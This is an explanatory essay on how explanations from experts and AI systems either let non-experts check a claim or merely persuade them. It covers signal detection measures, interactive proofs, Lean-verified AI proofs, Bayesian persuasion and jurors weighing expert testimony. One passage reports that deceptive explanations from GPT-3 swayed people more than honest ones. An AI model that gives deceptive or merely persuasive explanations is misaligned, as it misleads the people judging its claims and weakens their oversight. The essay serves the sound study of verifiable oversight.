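# Explanations that let non-experts check a claim, and explanations that only persuade

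## What separates an explanation people can check from one that only convinces them?

Experts and AI systems usually give non-experts reasons or evidence for their claims. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have measured how these explanations affect people. Some explanations help people tell true claims from false ones, while others only make people more likely to agree. The difference matters most when people couldn't have worked out the answer themselves, as with much of what jurors hear from expert witnesses and a growing share of what people read from AI systems.

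Suppose a program examines a large maze and reports that there is a way out. It could add that the search was thorough, that several long corridors run toward the far side, and that mazes of this design almost always have an exit. This may well reassure the reader, but the program could print the same text under a maze with no exit, and the reader would notice nothing wrong. If the program instead draws a line from the entrance to the exit, the reader can follow it and see whether it runs through a wall.

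The claim here is "There is a way out," a statement that is either true or false and that the reader must accept or reject. The paragraph and the drawn line are both explanations because each supports the claim. The reader is a lay judge, meaning someone who must make that decision without expertise in the matter. In some experiments, a weaker AI model takes this role. An explanation is checkable when it gives the judge steps or evidence they can test themselves, with results that differ depending on whether the claim is true. It is merely persuasive when it makes judges more likely to accept a claim by about the same amount whether the claim is true or false.

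A check must be able to give different results depending on whether the claim is true. Finding several long corridors that run toward the far side of a maze doesn't show whether the maze has an exit, because a reader could find them either way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise says that a check on an explanation of what happens inside a language model must be able to refute it.

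These two definitions are not exact opposites, because checkability depends on what the explanation offers a given judge, while "merely persuasive" describes its effect on the judge's decisions. A reader who glances at the line, finds it convincing and never traces it has received a checkable explanation but treated it like the paragraph.

### Verification, and why faithfulness is something else

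*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases a theory of AI advice on this distinction. Researchers had hoped that people would learn when to trust AI systems if the systems showed their reasoning, but the experimental results were mostly disappointing. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. Their standard for success is "complementary performance", where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They require this because a person can easily improve by deferring to a better adviser without overseeing it.

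Without the drawn path, the maze reader can trust the program blindly, ignore it, or solve the maze. With the path, the reader catches the program's mistakes and has to solve only the mazes it got wrong. Explanations like this can help even when the AI is usually wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI labels images correctly only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people always tell whether a label is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the correct labels and does the rest unaided, which gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

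The maze path works like what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes a hard-to-find answer quick to check. AI systems rarely give explanations like this. They usually list or highlight the inputs that most affected their answers. Fok and Weld give two examples of highlighting. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference text that gives Ulm as his birthplace. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends in disappointment, and a reader who looks only at the highlights can't tell that the classification is wrong.

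An explanation can also help by exposing an obvious mistake. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a smudge outside the lung, a doctor should worry. Fok and Weld think such cases are too rare to make most explanations useful. Systems often give credible reasons for wrong answers, as with the film review. Sometimes the stated reason is bad but the answer is right, so a judge who rejects the answer because of the reason makes a mistake. Even a judge who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

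They concede that the theory may look self-evident. But much of the field was pursuing a different property, faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation can lack it. The usual contrast is with plausibility, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also calls "persuasiveness". An explanation is plausible if it seems logical to its audience, whether or not it is correct.

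Verifiability is separate from both. If the maze program spent an hour hitting dead ends before it found the exit, and then drew only the short route, the drawing would misrepresent the search but still prove that there is a way out. A printout of all the numerical weights in a large linear model is faithful, but no non-expert could use it to decide whether the model's answer is right. Fok and Weld conclude that for an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability.

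That conclusion is limited to single decisions. Over many decisions, as they acknowledge, faithful explanations may teach people what a system is good at, and developers who want to debug a model need to know what it did. Faithful explanations also matter when the claim is about the system itself. If a bank says that its model ignored an applicant's age, someone checking that claim needs an account of how the model reached its answer, not an argument that the loan decision was correct.

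The thesis would also be circular if researchers called an explanation verifiable because it helped, since no result could then count against it. It makes a prediction only if someone can say beforehand which explanations a given judge could check. That is easy for the maze but may not be for a medical argument of several pages.

### How much a judge can check

Verification is a matter of degree. A path that covers 90% of the route through a maze leaves the reader a little work, but Fok and Weld expect it would still help. Some checks work in only one direction. If a path runs through a wall, the reader can reject that path but can't conclude that the maze has no exit.

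A small change to the question can make an explanation much less useful for checking the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the claim is that exit B is the nearest. A path to B no longer helps much, because the reader knows nothing about the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would restore the benefit. This would help the reader compare the exits, but they would still have to trust that each path is the shortest one available, so they could check only part of the claim.

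Whether people can check an explanation also depends on what they know. Tracing a path through a maze requires knowing that paths may not cross walls, which everybody knows, but reading a medical scan requires knowing where the organ is. On some tasks, nobody can verify much. No explanation written today can settle whether a released prisoner will offend again, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

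Psychologists met the same problem in groups of people solving puzzles together. Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whose work from 1980 Fok and Weld draw on, asked when one member who has the right answer can bring the others round. Their answer was that the solution must be "demonstrable", which takes four conditions:

- The group shares a system of words or mathematics.
- That system contains enough information for a solution.
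- Members who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
- The member who has it possesses the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

Whether people can check an explanation depends partly on how much time they have, a factor that usually gets too little attention. A proof that a lay judge could work through in an afternoon may only impress a judge who has two minutes.

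People sometimes check only part of an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines and trivia statements as true or false, then saw feedback from GPT-3, an early language model by present standards. Half of the explanations were deceptive, and these changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did. But deceptive explanations were less credible when the stated reason did not logically support the conclusion. A plausible reading is that people could check whether the reason supported the conclusion, since both were on the screen, but could not check whether the reason was true.

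### Measuring judgment separately from agreement

Judges' overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped them check a claim or only persuaded them. Suppose a judge sees 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. With no explanation, the judge accepts 70% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. The judge therefore correctly accepts 42 true claims and correctly rejects 24 false ones, for a total of 66 right.

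Now the adviser adds a persuasive explanation to every claim. The judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, which gives 54 correct acceptances and 12 correct rejections. The total is 66 right, the same as before, so the score alone doesn't show that the explanations changed the judge's mistakes. The judge used to reject 18 true claims and accept 16 false ones, and now rejects 6 and accepts 28. With a checkable explanation, the judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, and gets 86 right.

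| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Right out of 100, if 60 are true | Right out of 100, if 90 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 66 | 69 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 66 | 84 |
| Checkable explanation | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 86 | 89 |

The columns headed d′ ("d-prime") and c come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard calculations. The theory assumes that each claim leaves the judge with an impression of some strength. True claims leave stronger impressions than false ones on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two overlapping bell curves. The judge picks a cut-off and accepts every claim whose impression is stronger than that.

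Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the judge cannot tell true claims from false ones. Acceptance bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the judge is lenient and accepts claims on weak evidence, and a positive c means the judge is strict. The formulas use only H, the share of true claims the judge accepts, and F, the share of false claims the judge accepts.

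d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 40% becomes −0.253. For the judge without explanations, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and c is minus half of 0.524 − 0.253, or about −0.14. d′ grows as the two acceptance rates move apart, and c falls as both rise. With the persuasive explanation, d′ is almost unchanged (the drop to 0.76 comes from using round percentages) and c falls to −0.90. With the checkable explanation, d′ nearly triples and c hardly changes.

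Suppose next that the adviser is more reliable, and 90 of the 100 claims are true. The judge accepts true and false claims at the same rates as before, and now gets 69 right without explanations and 84 with persuasive ones. The score is higher with explanations because they make the judge agree more often with an adviser who is usually right. The judge is no better at telling true claims from false ones, so d′ is the same with and without explanations.

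In this example, persuasion raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on true claims and lowers it by 30 on false ones, so the two effects cancel when 60% of claims are true. If only 30% were true, the persuasive explanation would lower the judge's score from 63 out of 100 to 48. If 90% were true, a judge who accepted every claim unread would score 90, while a judge with checkable explanations would score 89. But the judge who accepted everything would accept all ten false claims, whereas the judge who checks would accept two. Whether the extra point is worth it depends on how much harm a false acceptance does.

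Benk and Miller (2026) report a result close to the pair of 66s in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them planted to mislead. Some participants worked alone. Others received an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help, and one group could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′, which measures how well people tell when the theme is present from when it is absent. They did differ in their cut-off, which is how much evidence people needed before saying the theme was present. The cut-off fell in every group that saw a recommendation, and it fell most, by 0.34, when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had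 no effect on the cut-off. The parallel is imperfect, since readiness to say that a theme is present is not quite the same as readiness to believe the adviser.

An explanation can make people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate, even if it isn't written to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People's accuracy was about the same in every condition. Neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in how often people followed the AI. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone. An exploratory analysis suggested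 that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

Researchers use "overreliance" for following an adviser's answer when it is wrong, and "underreliance" for rejecting an answer that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure them. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot by itself show whether people told good advice from bad. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, which cannot show it either. Trust ratings are even weaker evidence, because people can give high ratings to a system that happens to share their opinions.

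Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible, and it seems perverse to call that overreliance the one time the AI is wrong. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. This objection is hard to answer for a single decision. It has less force against acceptance rates over many claims, because those are used to test whether explanations made false claims easier to spot, not to blame a person for one unlucky case.

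### Confidence can rise on its own

Calibration is the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence on a set of decisions gets about 80% of them right. A common way to measure calibration error is to sort decisions into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more decisions. If the judge in the example reported 70% confidence on every decision before the persuasive explanations and 90% after, the error would grow from 4 points to 24, even though the judge got 66 right both times.

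Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. A judge who knows that 60 of the 100 claims are true can assign every claim a 60% chance and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the true claims from the false ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both how confident people were in language models' answers and how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Participants read answers from older models, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their score for telling answers apart was how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 on multiple-choice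 questions and 0.78 on trivia, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey. In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident, but people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of how sure the model was.

An explanation can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is a small group, but Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using 2,730 judgments about a household energy forecast, with two AI models standing in for lay readers.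 Well-written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they raised the judges' stated confidence. A control with placebo text showed that the rise came from the presence of text, not its content. People might not respond to the placebo in the same way, since AI judges have their own quirks.

### When persuasion helps

Persuasion can still be useful, because a true claim does no good until somebody believes it, and people often resist correct advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they rejected its advice 80% of the time. If H is the rate of following correct advice and F the rate of following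 wrong advice, the formulas above give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. This means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and had a strict cut-off for accepting it. The AI was right in about three out of five of these disagreements, so people would have done better by always switching than they did by choosing case by case.

In one of the datasets, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that simply accepting more of the AI's advice would have raised people's accuracy considerably, even if they got no better at telling its good advice from its bad. An explanation that only made people more willing to accept the advice would therefore have made them more accurate.

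A lay judge who has seen that an adviser was right on 87% of similar claims has a reason to be lenient. A fluent explanation doesn't give the judge that reason, because an adviser who is wrong half the time can produce one just as easily.

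## When can people check a claim they could not have worked out themselves?

Many problems besides mazes have certificates that make an answer much easier to check than to find. Fok and Weld give the example of graph colouring. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and the problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour every dot so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A graph of 100 dots has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, a number with 48 digits, and nobody knows a method that is quick on every graph. But anyone who receives a coloured graph can check it by comparing the colours at the two ends of each line, which takes only 300 comparisons for a graph with 300 lines.

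Graph colouring belongs to a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Mazes are easier, because a computer can also find the route quickly, but for a person, finding the route is still harder than tracing it, much as finding a colouring is harder than checking one.

The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. One colouring with a clash doesn't show that every colouring has one, just as a path through a wall doesn't rule out a legal path elsewhere. A maze program could support "there is no way out" by shading every square that a walker can reach from the entrance. The reader could then confirm that walls enclose the shaded area and that the exit lies outside it. Some graphs also have a simple certificate that three colours aren't enough, such as four dots that all have lines to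 one another. But nobody has found a type of certificate that is short for every graph that needs more than three colours, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An adviser who correctly says "no" may therefore have no short certificate to offer.

### Checking by asking questions

Sometimes a listener can check a claim by asking questions that the speaker could keep answering correctly only if the claim were true. Suppose a friend says two brands of cola taste different, but the listener can't tell them apart. The listener tosses a coin to choose a brand, pours it out of the friend's sight and asks which one it is. A friend who is only guessing has a 50% chance of being right each time, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. Ten correct answers in a row would therefore give the listener good evidence that the colas taste different, even though the listener still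 can't taste the difference.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A prover, who may know or compute far more than the verifier, makes a claim, and the verifier asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. An interactive proof must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than a small probability, however clever or dishonest the prover is.

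In signal detection terms, completeness keeps H high and soundness keeps F low. Soundness is a stronger guarantee than a low F in an experiment, because an experiment measures F only for the explanations its participants saw.

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check on the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a prover supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B. The verifier can check this with about three million multiplications:

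1. Toss a coin for each column of C, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call the resulting list r.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two lists of numbers, and reject C if they differ.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If the coins give r = (0, 1), the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and rejects the claim. If the coins give r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error.

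A correct product always passes, and the University of Washington's *Lecture 13* proves that a false one passes at most half the time. Once every coin has landed except the one for the column of a wrong entry in C, heads adds that entry's error to the total for its row, and tails leaves it out. These two totals differ, so at most one of them can match the correct total. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois show that the chance of t independent rounds all missing an error is at most 1/2ᵗ, which is about 3% for five rounds.

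The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found C or whether the prover is honest. But the prover must hand over C before the verifier tosses the coins, because a prover who knew the results in advance could write a wrong matrix that passes the check.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check perfectly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask what happens to the theory's guarantees when the verifier is a person who gets tired and makes mistakes.

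In their protocol, a language model makes a claim and can't change it during the review. In each round, the reviewer asks for a detail, the model supplies it and the reviewer checks it. If a check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim at once. If it passes, the reviewer adds to a running total of evidence, and accepts the claim when the total reaches a threshold chosen beforehand. A reviewer who runs out of rounds also rejects the claim. Reviewers may ask questions only to understand the argument, but these use up rounds and add no evidence.

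How much evidence a pass provides depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer does the check correctly, and let k be the lowest chance that the reviewer does it correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim gets through a round with a probability of at most

1 − k(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and after each pass the reviewer divides it by the probability that a false claim would have passed that check. To keep false acceptance at or below 5%, the reviewer accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

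Suppose a reviewer uses Freivalds' check (q = 0.5) and carries out 98% of checks correctly. The formula then gives a false product a chance of at most 0.51 of passing each check. Each pass therefore nearly doubles the evidence, to about 15 after four passes and 29 after five, so the reviewer accepts after five. The chance that a false product passes all five is at most 0.51⁵, or 3.5%, slightly higher than the 3.1% (1 in 32) for a perfect verifier.

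But a true product has to survive five checks too, and a single mistake by the reviewer can sink it. The chance of five checks without a mistake is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Every further check makes false acceptance less likely and puts true claims at more risk:

| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
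| 20 | under 0.001% | 67% |

These figures are for a model that always gives an adequate answer. If it sometimes cites the wrong record for a true claim, the guarantee for true claims weakens further. The guarantee against false claims holds even if the model is dishonest and adapts its answers to the reviewer's earlier questions.

Small checks also use up the reviewer's attention. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to review a 20 × 20 matrix product with the same total effort, aiming for at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance. Multiplying the matrices in full would expose any error, but they assume that the reviewer does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so false acceptance could reach 6.2%. With five rounds of Freivalds' check, false acceptance is at most 3.3% and true acceptance is at least 91%. Four rounds would allow too many false acceptances, and six could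 lead the reviewer to reject too many true claims. This comparison depends on a guess about how taxing the full multiplication is. If it is half as taxing as assumed, it meets both targets and has a higher true acceptance rate of 96.6%.

### Why spot checks can miss a single fault

No check like Freivalds' is known for most claims. Zhang and colleagues' main example is the claim that a conference schedule drawn up by a language model has no conflicts. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements. There is one for each session, that its speakers and room are available, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, a check for a shared room and a check for a shared speaker. The organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

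If the schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that requirement. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passes in a row to keep the chance of wrongly accepting the schedule to 5%. Someone with time for only 20 checks can't gather enough evidence to accept any schedule, so has to reject even the good ones. If the organiser follows up suspicious answers in most rounds and picks at random in only a fifth of them, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663, because the theory counts only the random picks as evidence. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker.

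Spot checks work much better when faults are common. If the organiser knew that any bad schedule would break at least ten requirements, 32 passes would be enough.

Freivalds' check can catch one wrong number among a million because each round combines numbers from about half the columns, so an error anywhere has at least an even chance of changing the result. Checking a random entry of the product would be as weak as checking a random pair of sessions. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that they can rewrite any NP certificate so that a false claim always produces faults in a large share of places. A verifier who reads only a few random places will then probably find one. This result, the PCP theorem, helps algorithms check claims, but a conference organiser could not understand a rewritten certificate.

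Nobody yet knows how well people would carry out such a review. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model as the reviewer instead of a person. It questioned the first model freely without running any of the prescribed checks, so the guarantees don't apply. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the steps that mattered. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better as a reviewer of GPT-5.5, accepting 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

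### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can avoid human error by having a computer check their proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof justifies every step from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program mathematicians most often use to check such proofs. Writing them used to be very slow. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of code.

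On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He made it with Claude, the company's model, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. A written version runs to 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yet the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof in only a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

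They used four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the claim in ordinary mathematics?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove that statement, rather than a different one?
- Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in Lean?

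Someone who knows no number theory can find out whether the code compiles, given a powerful enough computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 files that compiled without an error, and dozens of other people compiled that code too.

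*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs found during 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

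It takes expertise to tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would at least reject any attempted proof of this statement. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended claim is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

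Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a case on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3, which sum to 6, then satisfy the condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks because it is a valid proof of a trivial statement that only looks like Goldbach's conjecture.

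The Riemann proof avoided this problem because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other results are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of its theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, as Buzzard points out, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does. The formal statement of another AI-proved theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

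Even if the formal statement is right, the written argument may differ from the one the computer checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. A successful check in Lean therefore gives readers no assurance about the steps in the written proof.

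Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. That is fair for someone who only reads the announcement. But this kind of authority is unusual because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check and publish a failure. A lay judge can reasonably take that into account rather than rely on an expert's credentials alone.

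The check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true, so mathematicians could be sure of the proof without any of them understanding it. On the day of Alpöge's release, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, for human readers. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours, which put it in doubt.

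### Whether checking is worth the effort

A person who could check a claim may still decide not to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the model, the benefit of checking is proportional to how often the AI is wrong. If it errs once in 100 tasks instead of once in 10, a check takes the same effort but brings a tenth of the benefit. Once errors are rare enough, a sensible worker stops checking. The change can be abrupt, so two people with nearly the same skill at spotting errors can behave quite differently. An employer who loses more from errors than the worker does may end up worse off, even though the worker reasoned correctly.

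### Speakers who choose what to show

A judge who does not check a claim can still reason about why the speaker chose this evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) examines how well that protects a judge who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

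The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

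Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with this result has a 30 in 60 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that half of them are innocent. The verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had no evidence and acquitted everyone, but the 30 errors are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

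The investigation gives the judge information, since a result that points to innocence is always correct. But the prosecutor has designed it so that the judge gets no benefit from that information, even though nobody has lied and the judge has made no error.

The prosecutor's influence is limited because a judge who reasons correctly can't be too suspicious or too trusting on average. Here, the judge puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages to the original 30%. A stricter judge also gets better evidence. If the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can include only about three innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones, and about 97% of verdicts are right.

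Real judges often know less than the judge in this model. They may not know how many tests the prosecutor ran, or whether the prosecutor left out contrary results. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) models speakers who can withhold facts. These speakers can't state anything false, but they can be as vague or silent as they like.

A sceptical listener can sometimes get a single speaker to reveal everything they know. Suppose an inspector has given a used car a score out of ten, and the buyer knows the seller has the report. A seller with a ten will show it. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has nine or less, so a seller with a nine will show it too, and so on down the scale. This works only if the buyer knows what information the seller has and what the seller wants, and treats silence as bad news.

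Milgrom and Roberts show that competition among informed speakers can make up for a listener's lack of shrewdness. Suppose that whenever the listener is about to make the wrong decision, at least one speaker would prefer the decision that the full facts support. That speaker has a reason to disclose the missing facts, so the listener makes the same decision as someone who knew everything, without having to work out anyone's motives. Courts with opposing lawyers seem to fit this description, and proposals for AI debate rest on a related hope.

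The result depends on strong assumptions. The speakers' interests must conflict on the claim being checked. If two contractors would both profit from an unnecessary repair, neither has a reason to tell the homeowner that the roof is sound. The speaker who would gain from correcting a mistake must also have the evidence, which a poorly funded defendant may not. False statements must also be impossible, or at least easy enough to expose that nobody risks making them.

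The listener must also understand each fact once somebody discloses it. Suppose two statisticians disagree about how likely a DNA match would be by chance, and each gives the jury a complete calculation. If the jurors can't follow either calculation, they still have to decide which statistician to believe, even though they have all the evidence.

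## How do jurors judge expert testimony they only partly understand?

Jurors who can't follow an expert's calculation still have to reach a verdict. In 1901 Learned Hand, then a lawyer and later one of America's best-known judges, asked how a jury could choose between two experts whose experience was "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Courts call experts because jurors don't know enough to decide the matter alone, and then ask them to judge which expert is right. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call this the fundamental paradox of expert evidence. Judges face it too when they decide which experts a jury may hear.

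In 1993 the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether experts should educate jurors, so that jurors understand the reasons and draw the conclusion themselves, or ask jurors to defer to the expert's conclusion. Allen (2013), in *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence*, describes most trials as educational events, where whoever decides the facts should be able to understand the evidence and reason about it.

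A toxicologist can't pass on years of training to jurors in an afternoon. It is quicker for jurors to defer to an expert, but then they need some way to tell which expert to trust, especially when two disagree. Hans (2025) argues in *Juries Judging Science* that jurors only have to understand the testimony well enough to apply it to the case. In one trade secrets trial, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but the legal scholar Richard Lempert thought the verdicts they favoured were sensible, with one exception, because a fair result didn't depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would.

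### When jurors rely on credentials

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish central processing, in which people weigh a message's content, from peripheral processing, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials, manner or number of arguments. People rely on cues when they don't care enough to follow the content, or when they can't follow it. Most jurors probably do care, so the worry in court is that they will rely on cues when testimony is too hard for them to follow.

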